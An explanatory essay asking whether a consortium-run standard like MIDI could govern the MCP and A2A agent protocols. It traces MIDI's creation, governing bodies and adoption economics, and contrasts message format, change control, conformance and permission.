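# Could a consortium-maintained open standard like MIDI govern how AI agents connect to tools and each other?

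## What are MIDI, MCP and A2A, and what could it mean for a standard to govern?

MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, is an interface standard, a published set of rules that lets products from different makers exchange messages. Rival manufacturers of electronic instruments agreed on it in 1983, and a keyboard made this year can still control a synthesizer made then, given the right cable.

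Two newer interface standards do a similar job for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps for a user or organisation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other, so that one can hand a job to another. Use has spread quickly. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

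Trade associations maintained the MIDI standard, and companies adopted it voluntarily, since no law ever required them to. Since August 2026 an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, has maintained both agent protocols, MCP and A2A. Whether MIDI's arrangement could also govern how AI agents connect depends largely on what "govern" means. The word covers at least four different jobs, which are easier to tell apart after seeing what the machines send each other.

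### One note

When you press middle C on a MIDI keyboard, it sends three bytes down a cable. In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use for bytes, they are 90 3C 64.

| Byte | In binary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1001 0000 | Start a note (1001) on channel 1 (0000) |
| 3C | 0011 1100 | Note number 60, which is middle C |
| 64 | 0110 0100 | Velocity 100 out of 127: how hard the player struck the key |

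The first bit of each byte is 1 for a status byte, which gives the kind of message, and 0 for a data byte, which holds a value. That leaves seven bits for the value, so it can't exceed 127. Channels are numbered from zero in the message but from one on the instrument's front panel, so 0000 means channel 1 and 1111 means channel 16. A synthesizer set to channel 2 ignores a message sent on channel 1.

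The original cable carries 31,250 bits per second, one after another. Each byte has eight data bits plus a start bit and a stop bit, so it takes 10 ÷ 31,250 seconds, or 320 microseconds. A three-byte note message takes 960 microseconds, or just under a millisecond. Notes are sent one at a time, so a ten-note chord takes 9.6 milliseconds. A shortcut called running status lets the sender leave out a status byte that would only repeat the last one, which shrinks the chord from 30 bytes to 21 and its sending time to 6.7 milliseconds.

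When the player lets go of the key, the keyboard sends another short message to stop the note. The synthesizer doesn't reply to either message, and neither contains a sender's name, a password or a version number. The sound depends on the receiving instrument, so the same three bytes may produce a piano note, a snare drum or nothing. Other MIDI messages handle pedals, pitch bend and timing, and each manufacturer defines the content of its own System Exclusive messages. But the note-on is typical, and on an ordinary synthesizer a stray one can at worst play a wrong note or a note that won't stop.

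### One tool call

MCP splits the work between three pieces of software. The host is the application that runs the language model, such as a chat app. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own laptop or across the internet. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. The host has the most responsibility. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it enforces security policies, handles the user's consent and withholds the full conversation from servers, so that each server receives only the information it needs.

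Suppose a user asks a chat app about the weather in New York, and the app is connected to a server with a tool named `get_weather`, the example on the *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification. The app's client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request. The server has replied with the tool's name, a one-line description in English and a schema, which formally describes the input the tool expects. Here, the only required input is a piece of text giving the location.

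The host puts this list in front of the model. The model reads the user's question, reads the description, picks the tool and fills in "New York". Nothing has left the host yet, and the host can still stop and ask the user. The specification's advice is that there should always be a person able to refuse a call. The verb is "SHOULD", though, which in standards-writing means strong advice; a flat requirement is "MUST". If nobody refuses, the client sends this:

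```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    },
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

The message follows JSON-RPC 2.0, an older general-purpose convention for asking another computer to run a function. It has a method, some parameters, and an ID that lets the sender match the reply to the request. MCP adds the `_meta` block, which gives the version of the standard in use and the optional features that the client supports (here none). The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject any request that lacks either. When the message travels over the web, the client also copies the method and the tool's name into the HTTP headers, the lines at the top of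 a web request, so a company's gateway can route or refuse the call without reading the body.

The server checks the request, looks up the weather and replies with the same ID, a `resultType` of "complete" and a few lines of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client passes the reply to the host, which passes it to the model, and the model writes the sentence the user reads.

If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns an error code. If the tool exists but the input is invalid, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation in plain English so that the model can correct the input and try again. If the server needs something from the user before it can finish, it sets `resultType` to "input_required", and the client collects the answer and repeats the call under a new ID with the answer attached. In a comment that the Model Context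 Protocol maintainers published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase described wanting this feature to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

This way of calling tools dates only from 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, a client had to open with a handshake, in which the two sides agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session number, which the client included in every later request. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that sessions caused trouble for busy services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests among them. A client with a session had to keep returning to the copy that had issued it, unless the operator built a shared store of sessions. The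 new version drops both the handshake and the session. MCP is now stateless, meaning each request contains everything a server needs to process it, so any copy can answer.

A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now hands out an explicit label like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol tools page warns that where a server checks who is calling, such a label "is a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's authorisation on every call, because knowing the label of somebody's basket should not be enough to empty it.

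The tool call is much larger than the note-on. Without line breaks and indentation it is 227 bytes, about half of them in the `_meta` block, and the original MIDI cable would need 73 milliseconds to carry it. The difference in vocabulary matters more. MIDI's designers listed the things one instrument can tell another to do and gave each a number, so a message means much the same on every device that recognises it, except for System Exclusive messages. MCP's designers fixed the verb, `tools/call`, and left the rest to whoever writes the server. The message would be just as valid if `issue_refund` replaced `get_weather` and an order number replaced the location. A language model chooses between the two tools using descriptions that the server's author wrote. The author may also attach a label such as "read-only" to a tool, but the client cannot tell from the label whether the claim is true.

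### One delegation

A2A is for jobs that are too large or too vague for a single function call. Its designers assumed that one agent would hand work to another without knowing how the other works inside. The developer Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the agent handing over the work can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It receives a description of the agent, an ID for the job, and progress reports.

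When a user asks an assistant to book a flight, the assistant may need to pass the request to a travel company's agent that it has never dealt with. It first fetches that agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the company's website (the path ends in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`). The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the web addresses and message formats it accepts, in order of preference, and the kind of credentials it requires. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows but does not require the company to sign the card cryptographically to show that it is genuine and unaltered. The assistant then picks the first format on the list that it can use and obtains its credentials separately, because A2A leaves that step to existing systems.

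The assistant can now send its message, "Book me a flight". The travel agent opens a task, A2A's unit of work, with an ID and a state that changes as the work proceeds. In the A2A Project's example, the state immediately becomes "input required" because the travel agent needs the departure and destination cities. The assistant replies "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task's ID, and the travel agent can continue the task.

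The travel agent may need approval, for example before it pays for the ticket. It can then set the task's state to "authorisation required" and leave the assistant to find somebody who can approve it. If the assistant is working for a third agent, it can pass the request up to that agent, which can pass it up again, so a chain of tasks may end up waiting for one person's approval. Once the booking is made, the travel agent marks the task as completed and attaches an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, such as an itinerary. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Once a task has ended, it accepts no more messages, and further work needs a new task.

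Some jobs take seconds and others take hours, so the assistant can check on them at intervals, hold a connection open to receive updates, or leave a web address for the travel agent to notify. The documents differ slightly on the simplest case, an ordinary message. According to Ghumare, it waits by default until the task has finished or needs something from the client. In the A2A Project's specification, the remote agent answers at once and keeps working. A developer who assumes the wrong behavior will see calls time out for no obvious reason.

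MCP and A2A can be used together. The travel agent would probably call tools through MCP to find a fare and charge a card, and an appendix to the A2A specification describes this combination of protocols. The travel company would handle those calls and any other systems involved without exposing them to the assistant, which only delegated the booking.

### Where standards come from

The standards lawyer Brad Biddle sorts technical standards by whether they come from a formal standards body, a consortium, or a single company that promotes its own design. In *How Many Standards in a Laptop?* (2010), Biddle, White and Woods identified 251 standards that let an ordinary laptop work with other products. They traced 44 per cent of them to consortia, 36 per cent to formal bodies and 20 per cent to individual companies.

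Formal standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. These bodies follow set procedures for ballots and objections, and they tend to be slow. A consortium is an industry-led body that maintains a standard but has no legal authority over those who use it. Companies often form one to move faster or to choose their own partners. The group behind USB is an example. A single company can also publish a design and promote it until others adopt it, as Adobe did with the PDF document format in 1993.

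Standards can change category over time. Adobe handed PDF to ISO, which published it as an international standard in 2008. MIDI began as an agreement between a handful of manufacturers and soon passed to trade associations in Japan and the United States. MCP and A2A each started as one company's project. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, about two months after launching it. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, so in Biddle's terms they have moved from single-company promotion to a consortium.

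Neither a consortium nor a formal standards body such as ISO can compel companies to follow its standards. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory.

### Four things that "govern" can mean

Governing through a standard can mean fixing the message format, controlling changes to the standard, making products conform, or deciding which actions to permit. People easily confuse these meanings, so they can mistake a good argument about one for an argument about all four.

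The most basic kind of governing is fixing the format. Someone has to decide that 1001 starts a note in MIDI, or that a tool's name goes in a field called `name`. For MCP, the final authority is a file of definitions written in the programming language TypeScript, and A2A has an equivalent file. This kind of governing takes very little power, because a manufacturer that ignores the format mostly hurts itself by making a product that can't communicate with anyone else's.

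Control over changes begins to matter once many products depend on the format. In the MCP release of July 2026, for example, someone had to decide that easier scaling was worth breaking older clients, since a client that opens with the handshake will fail against a server that supports only the new version. The same release added a rule, recorded on the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page, that a feature the maintainers have marked for removal must stay in the standard for at least twelve months. The Model Context Protocol site's versioning page sets the period at ninety days for urgent cases. So whoever controls changes can create extra work for firms that never took part in the decision, even though nobody forced those firms to adopt the standard.

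Conformance is whether a product does what the standard says, and whether anyone checks. A specification can mark many requirements "MUST" and still have no one to enforce them. For example, the sample request in the Model Context Protocol maintainers' announcement of the July release includes the client's name, which is optional, but omits the two `_meta` fields that every request must have. The maintainers probably shortened it to save space, but a server that strictly followed the new specification would have to refuse it. The sample in Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* has the required fields.

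In practice, shared code enforces some of a standard's rules. Ghumare reports that the earlier A2A software kit for Python allowed servers to mix two styles of reply in one stream, against the specification, and that the kit for version 1.0 raises an error when they do. This works well for developers who use the kit, but it doesn't constrain a company that writes its own code, and it can only catch faults that are visible in the messages.

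Deciding which actions to permit is a different kind of job. A permission lets a named party do a stated thing with a stated resource, and the giver can withhold or withdraw it. A MIDI note-on message has no field for permission and hardly needs one, since the synthesizer's owner gives all the permission necessary by plugging in the cable. A refund comes out of somebody's money, and the owner may have agreed only to refunds below a certain sum, for certain customers, until the end of the month. A server can receive a correctly formed request, in the current version of the protocol, from a product that would pass any conformance test, for a refund that nobody authorised.

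Both agent protocols address this. MCP has a framework for authorisation over the web, which builds on OAuth, the system that lets a person give one website limited access to an account on another. But the Model Context Protocol overview leaves this framework optional. The client's name in `_meta` is self-reported, so the overview advises against relying on it for security decisions. A2A is stricter in one respect, because a remote agent must check every request against the caller's rights. Each agent's operator decides what those rights are, and the A2A Project's specification says the boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol". Both standards give firms a way to request and refuse permission, but leave the decision to the firms that run the hosts, servers and agents. A consortium could therefore keep the format stable, manage changes with care and test every product on the market without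 having any control over whether an agent issues the refund.

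## How did rival manufacturers agree on MIDI, and who controlled it afterwards?

By 1981 several companies sold synthesizers with microprocessors inside, but these could exchange digital messages only with instruments from the same company. Sequential Circuits, a small Californian firm run by the engineer Dave Smith, had its own connection, as did Roland and Oberheim. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave Smith* (2013), Smith called this a dead end, because a converter between two makers' systems would have needed too much hardware and software for anyone to build. The industry was small, and the heads of these firms kept meeting at trade shows and telling each other that somebody should do something about the problem.

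### Five firms and one cable

Roland's founder, Ikutaro Kakehashi, made the first approach. Izuchi's *Systematized Survey of MIDI and Related Technologies*, a history for Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science, dates it to June 1981, at the Chicago trade show of the National Association of Music Merchants (NAMM). According to the MIDI Association's *MIDI History Chapter 6*, Kakehashi went to Tom Oberheim, whose company already sold a drum machine, synthesizers and a sequencer (a device that stores notes and plays them back on an instrument) that worked together. Oberheim suggested that the Japanese also talk to Smith.

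By late summer Smith had a proposal to show them. The five-page *The 'USI', or Universal Synthesizer Interface* (Smith and Wood, 1981) described a low-cost serial connection, which sends bits one after another. In the abstract, Smith and Wood asked for criticism and alternatives.

Smith almost certainly presented the paper in New York in 1981, although the MIDI Association's histories give different places and dates. One puts the talk in Los Angeles, and an older version of the chapter that follows it dates the talk to October 1982. The Audio Engineering Society's library lists the paper under the society's October 1981 convention. In Keyboard's *MIDI What is It* (1983), less than two years after the talk, synthesizer pioneer Bob Moog placed it in New York in the fall of 1981.

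The Japanese manufacturers saw the idea before it was presented at the convention. Smith and Oberheim met Roland, Yamaha, Korg and Kawai on 15 October 1981, during a musical instrument fair in Tokyo. Marcus Ryle, who was there for Oberheim's company, recalls in the MIDI Association's account that they kept the meeting secret. The four firms then met about once a month to work on the design.

They had many objections. Smith's interface ran at 19,200 bits per second and used eleven bits for each byte, so by Izuchi's figures eight notes would take 14 milliseconds to send. At MIDI's final speed, with ten bits to the byte, the same notes take under 8 milliseconds. Smith had also chosen the quarter-inch jack, the plug on a guitar lead, which made poor contact and could let electrical noise into the sound. The proposal also had no way to keep a drum machine and a sequencer in time with each other.

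Yamaha brought a new circuit to the December meeting. It used a photocoupler, which passes a signal as light, so that connected instruments don't share an electrical ground. In January Roland added the five-pin plug, the timing messages and the rule that a byte's first bit separates status from data. The group settled on 31,250 bits per second partly because it was easy to derive from a processor's clock (a million cycles a second, divided by 32). Sequential was concerned that five-pin plugs were uncommon in the United States, so the others agreed to allow a second type of connector.

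Smith told the magazine *Keyboard* in 1984 that the optical isolation had been Roland's idea, though he added that it was hard to say who had done what. Izuchi, who worked at Roland and drew on a Roland manager's notes, credits Yamaha. His account is more believable because he had reason to claim the idea for his own company.

In early 1982 Smith invited the whole industry to a meeting beside the NAMM show in Anaheim, California, and representatives of at least a dozen companies came. Most of the American firms weren't interested. Some wanted a faster and more expensive parallel connection, which sends several bits at once over separate wires, and others saw no point in a shared interface. Anderton reports in *Ikutaro Kakehashi* that Dave Rossum of the synthesizer maker E-mu preferred Ethernet, the computer-networking standard, which was more capable but too expensive for consumer instruments.

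Smith left the meeting thinking the project was over. According to Anderton, a Roland engineer came to Smith's hotel room that night with a message from Kakehashi "not to give up so easily". Before the show ended, Sequential and the four Japanese companies had agreed to go ahead by themselves and let other companies join later.

Accounts from the time are less bleak about the Anaheim meeting. Moog wrote in 1983 that it had added several improvements to the design. But it didn't produce a commitment from the American manufacturers. Smith and Wood merged their proposal with the Japanese one and sent the draft to everyone who had attended. Stanley Jungleib of Sequential wrote in a draft manual of December 1982, reprinted by the MIDI Association, that this draft "provoked no further comment from this continent". In the same manual, he described MIDI as the result of an "industry-wide consensus",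 which is generous, since five firms had agreed and the others had kept quiet. Izuchi thinks the lack of American interest helped, because the Japanese companies had only one foreign partner to settle the details with.

The five remained competitors while they did so. The draft allowed eight channels, and in July 1982 Sequential asked for sixteen because it was planning a keyboard that could play several different sounds at once and feared that eight would be too few. Smith didn't want to tell the four Japanese companies about it. They had no such product in mind and thought eight channels would do, but Roland, which handled the correspondence for all four, faxed its agreement on 23 July. This is why the note-on message described earlier has four bits for the channel.

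The name changed around the same time. Some participants worried that the word "universal" could cause trouble under antitrust law, which restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. The Japanese side suggested Universal Music Interface, or UMI, pronounced "you-me", and Smith countered with MIDI.

Sequential shipped the first MIDI instrument, the Prophet-600, at the end of December 1982. At the NAMM show in January 1983, Sequential and Roland connected a Prophet-600 to a Roland synthesizer with a cable, and a player used one keyboard to sound both. Most accounts say the Roland was a Jupiter-6. Smith remembered a JX-3P in a message for MIDI's twentieth anniversary, and Izuchi says both models were there. John Bowen, who designed sounds for Sequential, said the company had tested the Prophet only with another Prophet and had no idea whether the connection would work.

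### Three associations

At the time of the Anaheim handshake in January 1983, where popular accounts tend to stop, MIDI had no organisation, and outside Japan only Sequential had copies of the specification. Jungleib's draft manual said that it "neither possesses nor claims any authority over equipment design". Each manufacturer would decide for itself whether to support MIDI.

After the show, letters and phone calls about MIDI poured into Sequential. Smith disliked committees, so Bowen and Brian Vincik, a young engineer at Hewlett-Packard, took on the work. They planned a users' group, which became the International MIDI Association (IMA). According to the MIDI Association's *MIDI History Chapter 7*, the IMA would answer every letter, supply the specification to anyone who asked, assign manufacturers' numbers and keep a database of everyone who used MIDI. It also planned a laboratory to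 test all MIDI products before they went on sale.

The IMA did distribute the specification. The August 1983 version had 14 pages, named 14 companies and carried the IMA's copyright. The laboratory was far more ambitious and would have independently checked whether products conformed to MIDI. But the IMA couldn't make Yamaha or Roland hand over an unreleased keyboard, and its only income came from selling copies of the specification, which soon became easy to find elsewhere.

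The Japanese manufacturers organised separately and faster. Izuchi dates their liaison committee to 11 February 1983, less than a month after the NAMM demonstration, and gives its job as managing the standard and the manufacturers' numbers. Later that year it became the Japan MIDI Standards Committee (JMSC). By October it had 28 corporate members and 24 individual ones. That month its chair, Mitsuo Matsuki, wrote to the IMA with three principles, which the MIDI Association summarises:

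1. MIDI should remain open to the public.
2. The Japanese and international organisations should agree together on any change to the specification.
3. Individual manufacturers should be responsible for their own implementations.

The association says MIDI still works this way. Anyone could build to the format because it was open, and this openness later proved important to its adoption. Changes required joint agreement, so manufacturers on one side of the Pacific could not make them without those on the other. The rule on implementations made manufacturers responsible for checking their own products, which leaves little room for a testing laboratory with the power to hold a product back.

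Openness also had limits. In November 1983 the JMSC trademarked the name MIDI in Japan. The committee also told the IMA that its members would be companies making MIDI hardware and software, not end users.

The IMA, meanwhile, kept gaining supporters but no authority. Kakehashi joined in September 1983, and Apple and Lucasfilm followed in February 1984. The IMA set up a committee to guide MIDI's development, with Moog and people from Sequential, Yamaha and Oberheim, but it met only once, in January 1984. In May the IMA held a conference on music software in San Francisco. The British magazine *Electronics and Music Maker* reported that 219 people attended and that only four manufacturers had supported the conference: Korg, Kurzweil, Oberheim and E-mu. Many attendees felt that the manufacturers were snubbing them.

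*Keyboard* found much the same in June 1984. By then players were running into incompatible instruments. The magazine reported that some manufacturers refused even to acknowledge that the IMA existed, and none would explain why on the record. Roger Clay, who ran the IMA, complained that the manufacturers' engineers were too busy with their next products to fix MIDI's problems. "Who has authority?" he asked. Jim Mothersbaugh of Roland's American company wanted the manufacturers to meet and confront each other over the faults, as they already did in Japan.

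Mothersbaugh's approach won. By June 1984 the JMSC had told the IMA that it was writing a detailed explanation of the specification, and had recommended that American and European manufacturers form their own association, separate from end users. At that month's NAMM show, Sequential, Oberheim and the American arms of Roland and Yamaha decided to form one. That November, *Electronics and Music Maker* reported that Roland, Yamaha and Sequential were planning their own meeting at the next NAMM show and had not invited the IMA.

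The new body, the MIDI Manufacturers Association (MMA), is best dated to 1985, the year it began to work. Its first president, Rona, recalls in *MIDI From The Inside* that he started it in 1983. But he also says its first big meeting took place at a NAMM show in New Orleans, and the MIDI Association points out that NAMM met there only in 1985. Rona's own memo announcing the "first MMA meeting" also places it at the 1985 show. The documents point to a decision in June 1984, an organisers' meeting of about 14 companies in February 1985 and the New Orleans meeting in June 1985. The legal paperwork wasn't finished until 1987.

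Rona, a young composer whom Roland had hired to write software, volunteered to organise the MMA when nobody else at the table would. As the newest there, he had the least other work. He booked a small room in New Orleans expecting 20 or 30 people, and more than a hundred came. Karl Hirano of Yamaha, who headed the JMSC, told them that the Japanese committee recognised the MMA as the only technical group able to develop and ratify new MIDI protocols outside Japan. No government had given either body this authority, but each could claim to speak for MIDI because the other accepted the claim and the companies that mattered belonged to one or both.

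The JMSC's explanation came out at the same meeting as the detailed MIDI 1.0 specification. The committee had written the explanation in Japanese and the MMA had translated it, which led both groups to agree to write all future specifications in English. The explanation came with a standard implementation chart, in which a manufacturer lists the messages an instrument sends and recognises. A buyer could compare two charts before connecting two instruments, though the manufacturers filled in the charts themselves.

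The IMA reached an agreement with the MMA on how to work together, but eventually closed. Nearly all of this history comes from the MIDI Association, which is the MMA under its current name. It calls the IMA's plans "perhaps unrealistic" and describes Clay as a self-promoter, and a history by the IMA's members might differ. However, the magazine articles from 1984, whose writers had no stake in the MMA, support the central point that the large manufacturers would not work through a body they didn't control.

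The MMA was just as determined to keep governments out. Rona writes that the founders had watched other technical standards take years to pass through official procedures, and they didn't want that for MIDI. They set aside the questions of who would decide which products had earned an official MIDI logo, if there were one, and whether those decisions would stand up in court. Some years later, by Rona's account, a representative of an American government standards body warned them that MIDI was heading for lawsuits and destruction unless they followed proper procedure. The representative proposed dissolving the MMA and letting the Audio Engineering Society or its film and television counterpart take over. The MMA refused, and the predicted destruction never came. Only Rona's side of that meeting is on record.

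Japan took a more official route. In April 1996 the trade minister approved the Association of Musical Electronics Industry (AMEI), which absorbed the JMSC and its responsibility for MIDI. According to AMEI's *The news of the JIS establishments of MIDI* (1999), a government agency commissioned it to turn MIDI into a Japanese Industrial Standard, and the national standards committee approved the result on 20 January 1999. MIDI thus became a formal standard in one country about sixteen years after a consortium-style agreement created it.

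### Who gets a vote

The MIDI Association and AMEI share control of MIDI today. AMEI has 26 member companies. The MIDI Association has three kinds of member, and the MIDI Association's *MIDI Memberships* page sets out what each receives:

| Membership | Cost | Own manufacturer's number | Access to draft specifications | Vote on new specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Free | No | No | No |
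| SysEx ID only | $240, paid once | Yes | No | No |
| Corporate | From $600 a year, depending on revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Corporate members can also volunteer for the technical working groups. At an annual meeting, they elect an executive board to run the association and a technical standards board, which has maintained the specification since 1985. The MIDI Association (2022) reported holding this meeting three days after its yearly joint meeting with AMEI. Under the principle of joint agreement, a change needs the support of both organisations, so a majority in one can't impose it on the other.

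This gives the big Japanese manufacturers influence on both sides. Two of the four companies that founded the MMA were American arms of Japanese firms, and its first president worked for one of them. Recently Roland has had a seat on the MIDI Association's executive board and Yamaha one on its technical board, and both companies belong to the Japanese industry that AMEI represents. But they are far from controlling the association alone. A Microsoft employee has recently chaired the executive board, and the boards have included people from small companies such as Artiphon.

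Members also have to think about patents, because a company could help write its patented technique into the standard and then demand payment from everyone who used it. The MIDI Association's intellectual-property policy has a category for this risk called "essential claims", which are patent claims that any product following a specification would necessarily infringe.

Manufacturers' numbers are a smaller matter, but they are one of the few things the associations can withhold. A System Exclusive message begins with the number of the company that defined it, so that other makers' instruments can ignore the rest. Someone has to keep a list of the numbers, because if two companies had the same one, a synthesizer might read a rival's private message as its own. Sequential printed the first five numbers in the Prophet-600's manual, and the IMA and the Japanese committee both planned to assign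 numbers in 1983. A company now pays $240 for a permanent number, which it needs only to define its own messages.

Small firms have done fairly well under this arrangement, at least when they have taken part. Sequential was tiny next to Yamaha, yet it wrote the first proposal, chose the name and doubled the number of channels. When Moog asked manufacturers about their plans in 1983, the heads of the smaller companies gave forceful answers, while local representatives of the larger ones were cautious or evasive. A small company can now get a vote for $600 a year, though a developer who buys only an ID number gets none. Finding time is probably harder for a small company, because the association relies on volunteers and a large manufacturer can more easily spare an engineer for months of meetings than a two-person firm can.

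Musicians have never had a vote in either of the manufacturers' associations. The JMSC dropped its end users within a year, the MMA was set up without them, and once the IMA closed they had no organisation until the MIDI Association opened free individual membership in 2016. More than 30,000 people have since joined. They can download the specifications, post on a forum and take part in interest groups on subjects such as education and accessibility. The association says it wants their opinions on MIDI's future, but it doesn't have to follow them. A musician who dislikes how a company has implemented MIDI can complain to the company or buy from another one.

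## Why did manufacturers adopt MIDI when nobody made them?

Five companies had agreed on MIDI by the end of 1982. Every other manufacturer was free to ignore it, but nearly all adopted it within a few years. Economists would call this a coordination problem, because each manufacturer's best choice depended on what the others chose.

### Ten adapters or five ports

A common standard saves a lot of work. If five manufacturers each have their own interface and want all their instruments to work together, each pair of companies needs an adapter to translate between their systems. Five companies therefore need 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 adapters. With a common standard, each company designs one port, five in total. Adding a sixth company would take five more adapters without the standard, but only one more port with it. The 14 companies named in the August 1983 specification would have needed 91 adapters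 without a standard.

The same thing happens with two different kinds of product, such as AI agents and tools. If each of M agents needs a custom connector for each of N tools, developers have to write M × N connectors. If everyone uses one protocol, developers add it once to each agent and each tool, for a total of M + N implementations. For 20 agents and 500 tools, that is 520 implementations instead of 10,000 connectors.

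These savings are for the industry as a whole, but each company has to pay for its own port before it knows whether any other company will build one.

### Two firms and one decision

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models markets in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use compatible ones. This network effect can be direct, as when more people can be reached by telephone, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. MIDI had both kinds. A MIDI keyboard was worth more to a player who could also buy a MIDI drum machine, and programmers had more reason to write music software that would work with many companies' instruments.

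In the model, a buyer will pay a basic amount for the product, which varies from buyer to buyer, plus an extra amount for the size of its network. When two firms compete, each one can charge

price = A + v(y) − z

where A is the highest basic amount that any buyer would pay, y is the number of people in the firm's network, v(y) is the extra amount that buyers will pay for a network of that size, and z is the two firms' total sales. Katz and Shapiro set production costs at zero and scale the units so that each firm sells a quantity equal to its price. Its profit is therefore that number squared.

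Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 12 and buyers will pay an extra 9 for a network of 7 and an extra 12 for a network of 16. If two equal firms make incompatible instruments, each sells 7 at a price of 12 + 9 − 14 = 7 and earns 49. If their instruments are compatible, they share one network of 16, and each sells 8 at a price of 12 + 12 − 16 = 8 and earns 64.

Now suppose adding the common port costs each firm 5. A firm that adds it alone pays 5, but its network doesn't grow. The table gives firm 1's profit first and firm 2's second.

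| | Firm 2 adopts the standard | Firm 2 keeps its own system |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts the standard** | 59, 59 | 44, 49 |
| **Firm 1 keeps its own system** | 49, 44 | 49, 49 |

Each firm does best by matching the other. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to adopt the standard, it should adopt too, and earn 59 instead of 49. If it expects firm 2 to refuse, it should also refuse, because adopting alone would reduce its profit to 44. So two sensible firms can both refuse, even though both would rather have the standard. Farrell and Klemperer's later survey lists "wait-and-see" among the ways coordination breaks down. Jungleib's 1982 draft manual, reprinted by the MIDI Association, uses the same phrase for the manufacturers that stayed away from the Anaheim meeting.

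A firm can adopt without being certain that the other will. In this example, it gains 10 if the other firm adopts and loses 5 if it doesn't, so adopting is worthwhile if the chance that the other firm adopts is better than one in three. If the port cost 1 instead of 5, the firm would gain 14 or lose 1, and any chance better than one in fifteen would be enough, so a cheap port is worth adding even when the firm doubts that anyone else will add one.

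Firms aren't always equal, however, and a company whose own synthesizer, sequencer and drum machine already work together may do better without a standard. Katz and Shapiro show that a firm can dominate a market simply because buyers expect it to. Suppose buyers in the example will pay an extra 11 for a network of 10 but only an extra 4 for a network of 3. Then the large firm can sell 10 and earn 100, while the small one sells 3 and earns 9. With the standard, each would earn 59. The small firm would gain 50 but the large one would lose 41, so the large firm refuses, even though the two would earn more in total (118 instead of 109) and buyers would be better off.

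The small firm could solve this by paying the large one between 41 and 50 to join. Katz and Shapiro note that such payments, which could be licence fees, make agreement on a standard more likely. The large firm would probably lose less than in the model, which treats compatible instruments as interchangeable. A player who loved the sound of an Oberheim would still have had a reason to buy one.

Oberheim was the company most like the large firm in this example, since it sold a complete system, and it was slow to adopt MIDI. According to the MIDI Association, Oberheim was still releasing products with its own interface in June 1983, as was Fender. In November 1984, *Electronics and Music Maker* said Oberheim had come "reluctantly" to MIDI. But Tom Oberheim also had a technical objection. His system sent data over a fast parallel connection, and according to *Craig Anderton's Brief History Of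 MIDI*, he feared that MIDI would be too slow.

Roland is harder to explain with the model, because it was a large company with its own interface yet pushed for a common one from the beginning. It probably did so because neither it nor Yamaha, its great rival, could count on buyers choosing its system over the other's. Their position was therefore closer to that of the two equal firms in the table.

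In a market with many firms, a company that refuses to adopt a standard can't stop the others from adopting it. Katz and Shapiro find that when some firms make their products compatible, the firms left out sell less, provided that network effects aren't too strong. So a company that holds out tends to lose more sales as others join. Oberheim eventually dropped its own system in favour of MIDI.

Even companies that want to change may delay. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies markets where many people already own the old product and can only switch gradually. The first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so the market can stay with an old standard for too long. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which a market switches too readily and strands the owners of old equipment.

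MIDI's early makers reduced both problems by adding it to instruments that people already owned. *MIDI* (Moog, 1983) describes conversions that Roland was offering in 1983 for two of its older synthesizers, the Juno-60 and the Jupiter-8, which plugged into the synthesizers' existing ports. Owners could connect to other MIDI instruments without replacing their own. Digital interfaces were also only a few years old, so few people could be left with an incompatible one.

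Some economists think this literature makes coordination look too difficult. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists have often modelled network effects badly, and that firms can often deal with them through ordinary ownership and contracts. MIDI partly supports this view, because the five companies met and asked what their rivals would do instead of having to guess. But nobody owned the resulting standard, and no contract obliged other manufacturers to use it, so something else must have persuaded them.

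### Why this standard succeeded

The best-supported explanation is that the hardware was cheap. Moog estimated in 1983 that MIDI added about $25 to the list price of an instrument that already had a microprocessor. The connectors and cable for RS-232, a common computer interface, cost a manufacturer about $20 before any circuitry or labour. The $25 for MIDI also included the manufacturer's and the shop's margins, so the real difference was larger than these figures suggest. Moog also expected later changes to the specification not to affect the hardware, so a company could add the port without worrying that it would soon be out of date.

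Anderton makes the argument that the one-in-fifteen example illustrates. MIDI was cheap enough for a Casio home keyboard, so companies had little to lose by including it and would be ready to benefit if it succeeded. But in his other history, he remembers E-mu's Rossum, who supported Ethernet, telling him that Ethernet would cost only about $10 to implement. If Rossum was right, price can't fully explain why manufacturers adopted MIDI.

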